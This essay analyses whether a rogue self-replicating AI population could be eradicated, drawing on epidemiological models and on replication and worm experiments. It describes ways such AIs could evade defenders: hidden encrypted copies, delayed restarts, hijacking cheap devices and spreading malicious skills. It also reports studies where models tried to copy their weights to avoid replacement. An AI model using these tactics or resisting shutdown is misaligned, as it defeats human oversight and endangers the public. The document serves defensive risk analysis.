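HIV poses a similar problem. Modern drugs suppress the virus well, but it persists in resting immune cells. *Unified model of short- and long-term HIV viral rebound* (Conway, Meily and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of people who stopped treatment under supervision. The virus returned within a few months at most in about 90% of them. Among the rest, it came back months or years later in some and may never return in others.

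A single dormant infected cell can be enough to restart an HIV infection. *Real-Time Predictions of Reservoir Size and Rebound Time* (Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2016) models what happens when a therapy removes most of these cells and the patient then stops taking the drugs. The virus returns if one remaining cell wakes and starts a growing chain of infections. Removing 99% to 99.9% of the cells delays this by only a few months, and a cure in most patients may require removing more than 99.99%. Two patients in Boston had lost at least 99% of their dormant infected cells after stem-cell transplants, and standard tests could not detect the virus. They stopped treatment, and the virus returned after three months in one and eight months in the other.

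*Superinfection and the hypnozoite reservoir for Plasmodium vivax* reports a related result for a malaria parasite that lies dormant in the liver. If R₀ is above 1, one person carrying only dormant parasites can restart transmission, though transmission may also die out.

Dormant AI copies would differ from dormant cells in ways that both help and hurt defenders. A resting cell can wake by itself, but a file needs something to start it, such as a scheduled task on a machine that is still switched on, another running copy or a person. A stored copy also goes out of date as companies change passwords, patch software and retire the services it used. But dormant HIV-infected cells die and wake at rates that researchers can estimate, so each month without a rebound is evidence of a cure. Nobody has comparable rates for stored AI copies. A file can last for years unchanged, and an agent could schedule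 its restart for long after defenders have stopped looking.

The essay *Environments for killing AIs* (2013) imagined how a hunted AI might preserve copies of itself. It could put an encrypted copy into public file-sharing archives, perhaps inside a pirated program that people would not want to delete. Small "seeds" on hacked computers could wait before downloading and reassembling it. The AI could also pay an unsuspecting person to install it from CDs at a later date. The essay concluded that reinstalling the software on every computer in the world at once might not be enough. Instead of finding every copy, it proposed keeping a rogue AI away from most of the world's useful computing power, which amounts to containment. A commenter doubted that even this would work, since the AI could look for other ways back online.

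### Proving that nothing is left

Eradication lets defenders stop only if they know it has succeeded. A search that finds nothing is evidence that no copies remain, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the search could have found.

Suppose there is an even chance that one copy survived the campaign. Defenders then carry out a series of sweeps, each with a 50% chance of finding the copy if it exists. After k sweeps that find nothing, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a survivor remains as

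0.5 × 0.5ᵏ / (0.5 × 0.5ᵏ + 0.5) = 1/(1 + 2ᵏ)

After ten clean sweeps this is 1/1,025, or about 0.1%. That looks like good grounds for ending the campaign.

The calculation assumes that every sweep has a fresh chance of finding any survivor. Suppose instead that a tenth of possible survivors are in places that no sweep can reach, such as unplugged disks or servers in a country that refuses to cooperate. The chance that ten sweeps all miss a survivor is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.101, and the chance that one remains is

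0.101/(0.101 + 1) ≈ 9%

Further sweeps barely change this figure, so defenders can lower it only by searching in a different way. If a new method could reach half of the hiding places that the sweeps can't, and defenders used it often enough, the chance of a survivor would approach 5%.

The starting odds matter just as much. Assuming an even chance of a survivor is optimistic if the population was large and knew how to hide. If the chance was 90% before the sweeps and a tenth of hiding places are out of reach, it would still be about 48% after ten sweeps that found nothing.

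Doctors who treat HIV face the same difficulty even though they can test their patients directly. Hill and colleagues estimated that if a test of 100 million cells found no dormant virus, the patient had only about a 1% chance of being cured. That chance passed 90% only after the patient had gone more than ten years off treatment without a rebound.

### When the last copy is a poor target

Searching for the last copy makes less sense if the population runs on an open-weight model, because the weights stay public even after that copy is deleted. Deleting it removes only what the population has added, such as its instructions, stolen passwords, money and notes on which attacks work. Defenders can make much of that useless without finding the copy, by changing the passwords and fixing the flaws that the attacks exploit.

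Destroying the last copy achieves more when its weights are secret. If an AI stole the weights of a company's most advanced model, nobody could replace them from a public source, so destroying every stolen copy would leave the model only in the company's control. A lone copy of such a model would also be the least able to restart the population on its own, because the largest models need data centres. A small open-weight model can run in many more places, but eradicating a population built on one achieves less because its weights are still public.

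### When one survivor is enough

In RepliBench, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divide the abilities needed for replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, copying onto new computers and staying there for long periods. Once it is running, a lone survivor needs all of these without help, unless the campaign has left it some of the results. It can restart the population's numbers if:

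- it is a complete working copy, or can obtain the missing weights, software, instructions or computing power by itself;
- something starts it, if it is dormant;
- working alone, it makes new copies faster than it is likely to disappear, under whatever defences remain after the campaign, and its descendants can keep this up as they multiply.

For the new population to become as dangerous as the old one, two further conditions have to hold:

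- there are enough machines, money or victims for it to reach a harmful size, if the harm depends on size;
- it regains the access and tools that the harm requires before defenders notice it and respond.

A surviving copy that can restart the population may still fail through bad luck. In the simple birth-death model, a lone running copy has a 95% chance of founding a lasting lineage only if copying is at least 20 times as fast as loss. With ten independent survivors, copying needs to be only about 1.35 times as fast as loss for the same chance.

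## What changes if the threat keeps growing and improving?

The earlier $60 billion estimate for the present value of the cost of living with a rogue AI population assumes that it does the same $2 billion of damage every year. If the damage grows by 3% a year, its present value at a 5% discount rate rises from $40 billion to $2 billion/(0.05 − 0.03), or $100 billion, and the total cost of containment doubles to $120 billion. If the damage grows by 5% a year or more, the total cost has no limit.

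A population that improves might also become able to cause a catastrophe, such as the collapse of a country's power supply. Yearly damage figures are a poor guide to that danger because they can stay low until the year a catastrophe happens. A better measure is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet.

### How a yearly risk adds up

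Write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t. Its sum over T years is the cumulative hazard:

H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

The chance that a catastrophe has happened by then is

1 − exp(−H(T))

If the hazard starts at 1% a year and changes at a continuous rate g, then

H(T) = 0.01 × (e^(gT) − 1)/g

or simply 0.01 × T if it does not change. The table compares a constant hazard with one that grows by 10% a year and one that falls by 10% a year.

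| Path of the hazard | Risk over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 50 years | With no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9.5% | 18% | 39% | 100% |
| Growing by 10% a year | 16% | 47% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Falling by 10% a year | 6% | 8% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

All three paths look alike at the start, and two years of counting catastrophes would not be enough to distinguish them. But if the hazard falls by 10% a year, people could live with the AI population forever and face no more total risk than they would in ten years under a constant hazard.

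A falling hazard does not limit the total risk if it falls too slowly. For example, if the hazard after t years is h = 0.01/(1 + t/10), it falls to half its starting level after ten years and a third after twenty. The total risk still passes 10% within 20 years and 21% within a century, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

When the hazard grows, most of the risk comes in later years. On the growing path, the risk over the first five years is only about 6%, so defenders who spent five years preparing and then eradicated the population would avoid most of the 47% risk. A growing hazard is therefore a reason to eradicate the population eventually, but a reason to hurry only if the population also becomes harder to remove.

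The starting level matters as much as the growth. Nobody has measured the hazard from a rogue AI population, and 1% a year is only an illustration. If the hazard started at 0.01% a year and grew by 10% a year, the risk over 20 years would be about 0.6%, and the hazard would take 46 years to reach 1% a year.

### A race between two rates of improvement

Whether the hazard grows depends on the defenders as well as the AI. In a simple model, the hazard is proportional to the ratio of the population's ability to do harm to the strength of the defences. If the first grows at a rate u and the second at a rate v, the hazard grows at the rate

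g = u − v

The world is on the growing path if the rogue population improves by 40% a year and defences improve by 30%, and on the falling path if those rates are swapped. Evidence that AI agents are improving quickly therefore isn't enough to show which path the world is on, because that depends on the difference between the two rates, which can be small even when both are large.

A rogue population could improve through selection among copies, the agents' own learning and research, and newer models trained by other people. Each could improve the population at a different speed, and defenders would need different measures to slow each one.

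### Selection among copies

Natural selection requires copies to differ, to pass on their differences, and to leave more or fewer descendants because of them. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich take these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin and point out that software often doesn't meet the first. Most computer viruses have no source of variation, because computers copy files almost perfectly. AI agents could vary more, since they can rewrite their own instructions and tools.

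Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, starts from a standard result about the speed of selection. Let f be a copy's fitness, the number of copies it leaves in the next generation. If descendants inherit their parent's fitness exactly, average fitness rises in each generation by

Var(f)/⟨f⟩

where ⟨f⟩ is the average and Var(f) is the variance, a measure of how much the copies differ. If half the copies leave 1.0 copies each and half leave 1.2, the average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the average rises by about 0.009. Once the better half has taken over, the variance is zero and improvement stops. Selection by itself can only spread abilities that some copy already has.

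Selection can also be slow. If the members of a population each make 0.2 copies a day, a variant that makes 0.25 gains on them by 5% a day. If it starts as one copy in a million and does not die out early, it needs about 276 days to make up half the population. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that, in its model, adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted individuals are rare at the start.

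Fitness may not rise when AIs design their own descendants. Harris models this as a tree of possible programs, each of which produces new and possibly very different ones, and shows that average fitness can fall to zero. Average fitness reaches the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Rogue AIs could probably meet the second condition, because duplicating a file is easy. But the model keeps each program's fitness fixed, while defenders would keep changing the conditions that determine which copies do well.

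Even when selection works, it favours copies that spread, which may not be the ones that do the most harm. In Tierra, a digital ecosystem that the biologist Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago, programs competed for memory and processing time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how some evolved into parasites that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from other programs. Rogue AI copies that prey on one another might do less damage to everyone else. A copy that uses little of its host's processing power may also outlast one that uses more, because the host's owner has no reason to look for it.

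The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are less reassured. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient replicator would sooner or later divert what people need to survive, even if it were neither hostile nor especially intelligent. That danger depends on how large the population can become.

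### Does human control of selection help?

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish and power-seeking AI systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that people decide which AI systems to copy, as breeders decide which dogs to breed, and usually prefer obedient ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, not domineering. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, because an army could breed them to be lethal.

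Boudry and Friederich's argument mostly concerns AI systems whose reproduction people control, and by definition nobody controls the reproduction of a rogue population. They agree that AIs which "go feral" and compete without human supervision could pose a grave danger. They add that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Such planning makes it less certain that the AIs would become selfish, but it could also make them more capable much sooner.

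How dangerous a feral AI population becomes also depends on the model it descends from. A reader of Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits bred into their ancestors and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. A population descended from a helpful commercial model might likewise keep some of its training for a long time. One descended from a model that a criminal had retrained for theft would start out more dangerous.

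### The agents' own learning and research

Agents that learn can improve without waiting for a better variant to appear by chance. If one copy discovers how to avoid a bank's fraud checks, it can write the method down, and every copy that receives the file can use it. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting to a changed environment: selection alone, selection plus inherited learning, and a combination of both in which agents also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, the third is the fastest and selection alone is the slowest.

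Testing more variants brings diminishing returns. In the most favourable case in the model, the gain in speed from testing n variants grows roughly as 2 log n, so testing a million variants gives only twice the gain of testing a thousand. On harder problems, the gain levels off at a finite ceiling. This limits how much a rogue population could achieve by adding copies, but it also reduces the value of the defenders' much larger supply of computing power.

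Agents can get worse by testing variants of themselves against the wrong target. Lo and Zhao show that if the target is mistaken, testing more variants only moves agents towards it faster. For example, rogue agents might practise against last year's fraud checks and become very good at passing tests that banks no longer use. Failures in the real world would eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Defenders could make such errors more likely by keeping their current detection methods secret.

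A rogue population could improve its methods quickly while its underlying model stayed the same, because rewriting instructions and tools takes little computing power and training a new model takes a great deal. Large groups of agents can attempt advanced research if they have the hardware. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that about 10,000 of its agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. A rogue population of 10,000 copies might be large enough for such work, but copies running small models on household devices would lack the skill and computing power.

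### Newer open-weight models

The quickest way for a rogue population to improve may be to download a better model. People do the research, pay for the training and publish the weights, so the population only has to install the model on hardware that can run it.

The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, which only their developers can run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open models were two to six months behind when they came out.

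Other measures give a longer gap. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, which would make their true lead longer.

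These figures describe the largest open models, which most rogue copies could not run. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the previous version, Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes. Downloading it at 10 megabits per second would take 52 days, and running it would require a cluster of powerful processors. A population running on television boxes would have to wait for small models to improve, while one that rented large servers could upgrade much sooner.

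A better model might still lack some dangerous skills. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing the weights. The new model might also refuse the population's instructions or interpret them differently, so an upgrade could change the copies' behavior as well as their abilities. But such limits may not last, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further.

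A rogue population could improve by switching to new open-weight models only as long as developers kept releasing stronger ones. Each stronger release would make the population more capable even if it had learned nothing itself. If the releases stopped, the population could still use the models that were already public.

### Where growth would stop

No population can grow without bound. A common way to model a limit is

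dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of copies, g now stands for the net growth rate of a small population, and K is the ceiling, the largest number of copies the environment can support. Growth is nearly exponential while N is far below K and slows to zero as N approaches it. A population that doubled every five days would go from one copy to a billion in about 150 days if nothing stopped it, so it would run into a ceiling within months.

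Money limits how many copies can run on rented hardware. If a copy needs a processor that costs $1 an hour, it costs about $8,800 a year to run, and a million copies cost $8.8 billion a year. A criminal enterprise on that scale would attract banks' and police attention. Companies that legally sell AI agents' services would also compete with the rogue copies and push prices down towards the cost of computing power, leaving the copies little profit unless they stole.

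Copies on hijacked devices do not have to rent computers, but the supply of vulnerable devices limits their number. Zhou and Freeman needed 15 television boxes to run one model, so three million vulnerable boxes could support at most 200,000 such copies. Electricity would limit a population that used larger machines. A million copies that each needed a kilowatt would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, and the machines' owners and grid operators would probably notice the demand.

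The ceilings could rise, because better software can run the same model on fewer machines and the world's supply of computing power keeps growing. Defenders can lower them by patching devices or requiring hosting companies to check who their customers are.

Whether a ceiling protects anyone depends on how the population does harm. A ceiling of 200,000 copies on three million boxes would not rule out a network attack that needs a million machines, because the boxes themselves could send the traffic. If the danger comes from knowledge, such as a design for a biological weapon, a small group of very capable copies might be more dangerous than a million weak ones. A catastrophe that depends on such knowledge, or on access that a single copy can hold, would take far fewer copies than the ceiling allows.

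The risk keeps adding up even after the hazard stops growing. If the hazard started at 1% a year, grew by 10% a year for ten years and then levelled off at 2.7%, the risk over 20 years would be 36%, compared with 47% if the growth continued. Over 50 years it would reach 72%, compared with 39% for a constant hazard of 1% a year.

The AIs' dependence on people might also limit the threat. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that sometimes fail together and need people to restore them. If these AIs shrink the human population by harming people, they also weaken their own support, and under the model's assumptions they cannot reduce the human population to zero. This protection disappears if the AIs can restore themselves. It also offers little security against a single sudden attack, because it works gradually, through falling AI numbers.

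### Is there a point of no return?

Some AI safety researchers think that once an AI able to support itself, copy itself and adapt was released, people would permanently lose control of it, long before the worst harm occurred. The model's weights might already be on file-sharing networks, and copies could lie dormant on private computers. Shutting down the internet would stop deliveries of food and other necessities, and might still miss a copy that could restart the population. In their view, selection would meanwhile favour copies that preserved themselves and gathered resources, until one lineage could take control from people.

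This argument combines two claims, that the population could never be removed and that it would eventually win. The first can be true without the second. Influenza, for example, will probably never be eradicated, but there is no sign that it will end civilisation.

Critics mostly dispute the second claim. They argue that rogue AIs would have to hide from defenders while improving as fast as the leading AI companies, with a tiny fraction of those companies' computing power. AIs that earned or stole enough money to catch up would become easier to find. Some critics add that people will deploy millions of other AI systems on sensitive tasks, including AI research, and that a disloyal AI inside a leading company would be far more dangerous than one on a rented server.

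Defenders of the argument answer that rogue AIs could steal the companies' advances or use open-source work instead of matching the companies' research. They also doubt that governments would act in time, since a population that broke few laws and caused little visible harm might never seem worth shutting down. Even some who doubt that rogue AIs could compete with the leading companies think it would be difficult to shut down every rogue AI, especially if they worked in many independent cells.

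Boudry accepts that a feral AI population would probably be very hard to eradicate, partly because attempts to remove it would favour the copies best at evading removal. But he expects an arms race without a permanent winner, like the one between malware and antivirus software. He thinks catastrophe would require an AI that improved too quickly for anyone to respond, and he considers this very implausible because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey. He acknowledges that humans were an exception when they hunted several large animals to extinction, but he expects feral AIs to face competition from well-behaved ones.

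The comparison with malware is useful evidence that attackers do not always pull ahead. But people write and improve malware, so its history is weak evidence about attackers that do their own research. An arms race that neither side wins also leaves a constant hazard. If the hazard stayed at 1% a year, the risk of catastrophe over 20 years would be 18%, while at 0.01% a year it would be 0.2%. Boudry's forecast is therefore reassuring only if the two sides balance at a very low hazard.

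In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that when experts are uncertain and the outcomes they consider possible include the collapse of society, policy should prepare for the worst of those outcomes. They also argue that the ability of current systems to copy themselves in tests opens a path to uncontrolled evolution, even though evolution did not produce that ability. These arguments support early measures to prevent a rogue population from forming. They give less guidance once one exists, because an all-out campaign to remove it could also be disastrous.

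Better measurements would help decide between these views. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing whether the whole system around a model, not only the model, has what evolution requires. For a rogue population that already exists, defenders could track whether newly found copies are harder to detect than earlier ones, whether each takedown takes more effort than the last, and whether the copies are taking on tasks they used to fail. If defenders saw none of these changes for years, the case for a point of no return would look much weaker.

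### When the defenders' lead is enough

Defenders would have stronger models than the rogue population and far more computing power. If the population relies on open-weight models, this lead gives defenders early warning. They can study a dangerous new skill in the best closed models for about three months, or longer by some measures, before open models acquire it.

That is enough if they can put a countermeasure in place sooner. Suppose the time needed follows an exponential distribution, so a countermeasure that isn't ready yet is as likely to arrive tomorrow as it was on the first day. If countermeasures take 30 days on average, there is a 4.5% chance that one won't be ready within 93 days. If they take 180 days on average, the chance is 60%, and even a nine-month lead would only reduce it to 22%.

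Some defences can be changed quickly. A bank can change its fraud checks in a day, and an AI company can start refusing a suspicious customer's requests at once. Software fixes take longer because millions of people have to install them, and in the meantime a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's overview *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates. Devices whose makers no longer update them would stay vulnerable however good the defenders' models were.

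A lead also gives less protection against harms that a better model alone cannot block. If a rogue copy could help make a dangerous pathogen, defenders with a better model would still need vaccines, protective equipment and controls on laboratory supplies, all of which take time to put in place. For such harms, the danger depends mainly on how capable the rogue copies are and how well society has prepared, and much less on the gap between the two sides' models.

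If the leading AI companies paused their research for safety reasons, the defenders' lead would shrink. Rogue copies that relied on open-weight models would catch up within months and then stop improving, unless they could continue the research themselves. Critics of the point-of-no-return argument reply that a world able to organise a pause could also cut rogue AIs off from most computing power. But a pause might only require a few companies with known offices and data centres to agree, whereas cutting off a rogue population would require hosting companies and device owners worldwide to cooperate.

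## Do today's AI systems meet the conditions of the argument?

The argument for eradication rests on three assumptions: a rogue AI population can grow with no practical limit, a few survivors can restart it, and it improves over time. Nobody has yet had to remove such a population, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told an AI system to spread and counted how often it succeeded.

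The first tests covered the necessary skills separately. In 2025, Black and colleagues gave five leading models the 86 tasks in RepliBench and concluded that none then posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but no model had to carry out the whole sequence. Other researchers reported the same year that Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, could copy itself in 70% of trials, but they had given it access to the target computer. That left open whether a model could break into a computer and then copy itself onto it.

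### Breaking in and copying

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, combined the two steps in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent on one computer received a single instruction to take over a second computer and set up a working AI model there. The second computer ran a web application with one common vulnerability planted in it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The success rates in the table exclude refusals.

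| Model | Released | Runs refused | Success in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | – | 77 of 124 | 19% |
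| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | – | 1 of 26 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | – | 0 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 11 of 59 | 33% |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and that of OpenAI's models rose from zero to 33% in seven. Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single data-centre processor, did as well as GPT-5.4. Each figure is based on a few dozen runs, so the true rate for Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly be between about 65% and 90%.

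The Qwen models broke in more often than they copied themselves. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs, but in many of those the agent it assigned to copy it could not find the model's files. Qwen3.5-35B gained control in 36% of its runs and never made a working copy. Its successor, which is the same size, gained control in 81% and made a copy in 13%. Defenders shouldn't count on these mistakes, because newer models make fewer of them.

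Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. A lineage started by Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore continue with Qwen, which succeeded in 19% of the runs it did not refuse in the same test, or 7% of all runs. A criminal who wanted to release a worm could retrain an open-weight model to refuse less often.

A population also needs copies that make further copies. When Palisade used successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B as the next attackers, they succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. The weaknesses they had to exploit differed at each step, so the decline may not mean the copies were less capable. In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented server in Canada and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after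 the first instruction. Each copy passed on that instruction along with the weights, so later copies had the same goal of spreading. Palisade then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

A copy that succeeds in 33% of its attempts needs more than three attempts to do more than replace itself, and one that succeeds in 6% needs about 17. Each step across the four servers took a little under an hour, so the less successful copy would have to stay running and keep finding easy targets for about 15 hours. That might be easy on a neglected server but impossible on a well-monitored one. Palisade's targets had no defences beyond the application itself.

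A longer experiment came closer to measuring growth. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran 15 trials, each time releasing an AI worm into an isolated network of 33 machines for seven days. The network included Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, all with weaknesses common in company networks. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, and its longest line of descent reached seven generations.

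Growth from one machine to about 20 in a week means doubling about every 1.6 days. That rate is a poor guide to how fast such a worm would spread on the internet, where it would have far more possible targets but many machines would have no easily exploited weakness.

Many of the worm's copies were also incomplete. The worm ran its AI model only on machines with a powerful enough graphics processor (GPU). Copies on weaker machines sent prompts to one of these and acted on the answers. A copy that survived on a GPU machine might restart the whole population, but a copy on a smart device would first have to reach a GPU machine that still ran the model, or take over a new one without the model's help. Defenders with little time could clean the GPU machines first.

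The worm's model was small enough to run on a single GPU. Researchers, including Black and colleagues, had previously considered models of this size too weak to be a serious replication threat. Guan and colleagues argue that such models reason well enough but lack specialised knowledge, which their agent framework supplied when the model needed it. The 2025 conclusion is therefore out of date even for fairly small models. But the worm succeeded partly because people had designed its framework, and a rogue population would need to inherit a similar one or write its own.

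Guan and colleagues gave the worm no means of hiding because they did not want to help criminals. A company that watches its network closely might have found it within hours. A worm built to hide could last longer but might have to spread more slowly. The experiment measured how fast copies appeared under favourable conditions. The net growth rate also depends on how fast defenders would remove them, which is still unknown.

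### Cheap household devices

The owner of an expensive GPU server has reasons to notice a stranger's program running on it, but hardly anyone checks what a television box is doing. Zhou and Freeman therefore studied whether AI could replicate on cheap devices. Each of their experiments covered part of the replication process.

One experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could get an AI model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Conventional malware usually needs its developers to prepare for each kind of device, so a worm that could adapt by itself could run on more of them. However, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press account of the research, Qwen installed Llama 3.1-8B, a different small model, rather than a copy of itself.

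The experiment with 15 television boxes tested whether very weak machines could share a larger model. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. Together they ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 500-token reply would take more than 20 minutes, and an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to set up a new copy would take about three days. Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a population would double every few days is plausible for hardware this slow. The experiment showed that a population could run on these machines, but the researchers had divided the model among the boxes themselves, so it did not show that an AI could spread to them on its own.

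Criminals have already taken over devices like these in large numbers. 华尔街见闻 reports that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly television boxes and cheap routers, had more than two million devices at its peak. If each copy of the model ran on 15 boxes, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies. By the researchers' estimate, those copies would have a combined computing power of about 40 Nvidia H100 processors, which would fit in five standard AI servers.

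Such a population could be huge and still be able to do very little thinking. Its size therefore supports the first premise less than it appears to, unless the harm comes from the number of devices, as in a network attack.

The best-known result comes from a test in which Zhou and Freeman planted a worm on one of eight networked cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They gave it the task of spreading to the others and setting up a working AI model on each. When GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed it, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Smaller models managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

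GLM-5.2 was too large for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B, on each device. The Llama copies could not have directed the next round of spreading, and switching off that one server would have stopped the worm. Strictly speaking, neither model was replicating itself.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, assuming that small models keep improving at their past rate. Matching GLM-5.2 would not be enough for a small model to keep itself running on television boxes. It would have to do what GLM-5.2 did on a proper server, but at 0.39 tokens per second and with interruptions whenever someone unplugged a box.

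### What the critics of the Anthropic study dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. As Nolan reports, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had been explicitly told to spread and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what AI can do.

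The two sides largely agree on the facts. Zhou and Freeman disclosed the separate server and the open port on each imitation device, a network entry point that needed no password. They said the open ports made their result an upper bound on real-world success. The two sides disagree about whether experiments with these limits justify a warning that self-replication on household devices may be months away.

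The open port weakens this experiment more than it weakens the overall case for AI replication. In the studies by Palisade and by Guan and colleagues, the agents had to find and exploit a weakness before they could copy anything. Researchers had planted those weaknesses too, but a worm does not need every device to be insecure, and Kimwolf shows that attackers can find millions of insecure devices.

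The separate server is a more serious problem for the claim about household devices. Qwen3.6-27B and the worm that Guan and colleagues built directed their own spread from machines they had taken over, but those machines had far more powerful processors than any television box. None of the three studies combined a break-in, a self-directing model and cheap hardware, so a self-directing population on household devices is still a forecast.

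Kurtzer's complaint about orders applies to all three studies, but it offers little reassurance, because people have been releasing computer worms for decades and could order an AI to copy itself. Palisade cites two other studies on whether an AI would do so without being asked. In a 2025 study, over half of the tested models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. In a 2024 study, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after reading that their developer would replace them. Both studies used staged situations, and trying to replicate is much easier than succeeding.

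### Does removing the source end an infection?

The closest thing to an eradication experiment involves malicious code that AI agents spread, not copies of the agents. Some coding agents keep a library of small programs, called skills, which they write for one task and consult in later ones. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 harmless ones to test whether agents would reproduce the harmful code in new skills, and whether removing the original eight would end the infection.

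Across six models and 153 programming tasks, the agents wrote a new malicious skill in 20% to 42% of tasks. By the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted. One planted skill was enough to start an infection. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced new malicious skills in 19.6% of tasks when the library held one, and in 41.8% when it held eight, so removing seven of the eight would have reduced the initial rate by only about half.

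To test removal, Wu and colleagues ran the agents for five more rounds. After each round they replaced half of the library with newly written skills, and after the first they deleted all the planted ones. The results differed greatly between models:

| Model | After the planted skills were gone |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Infection rose to 68% of tasks by the fifth round |
| Gemma 4 31B | Rose by about 5 percentage points, to 29% |
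| Devstral Small 2 | Held steady |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Declined slowly |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Returned to the baseline at once |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Returned to the baseline at once |

In three of the six cases, the infection persisted without its source until the experiment ended. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it ended slightly above the 67% reached in a parallel test where the planted skills stayed in the library throughout.

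Wu and colleagues explain the difference with the same kind of branching process that gives a lone AI copy's chance of survival. On average, each malicious skill leads to

ρ = c × q × φ

malicious skills in the next round. Here ρ plays the part that R₀ plays for a disease, q is the number of times agents retrieve the skill, c is the chance that an agent copies the harmful code after reading it, and φ is the fraction of new skills that remain in the library. If agents retrieve a skill four times, copy it half the time and half the new skills remain, ρ is exactly 1 and the infection only just replaces itself.

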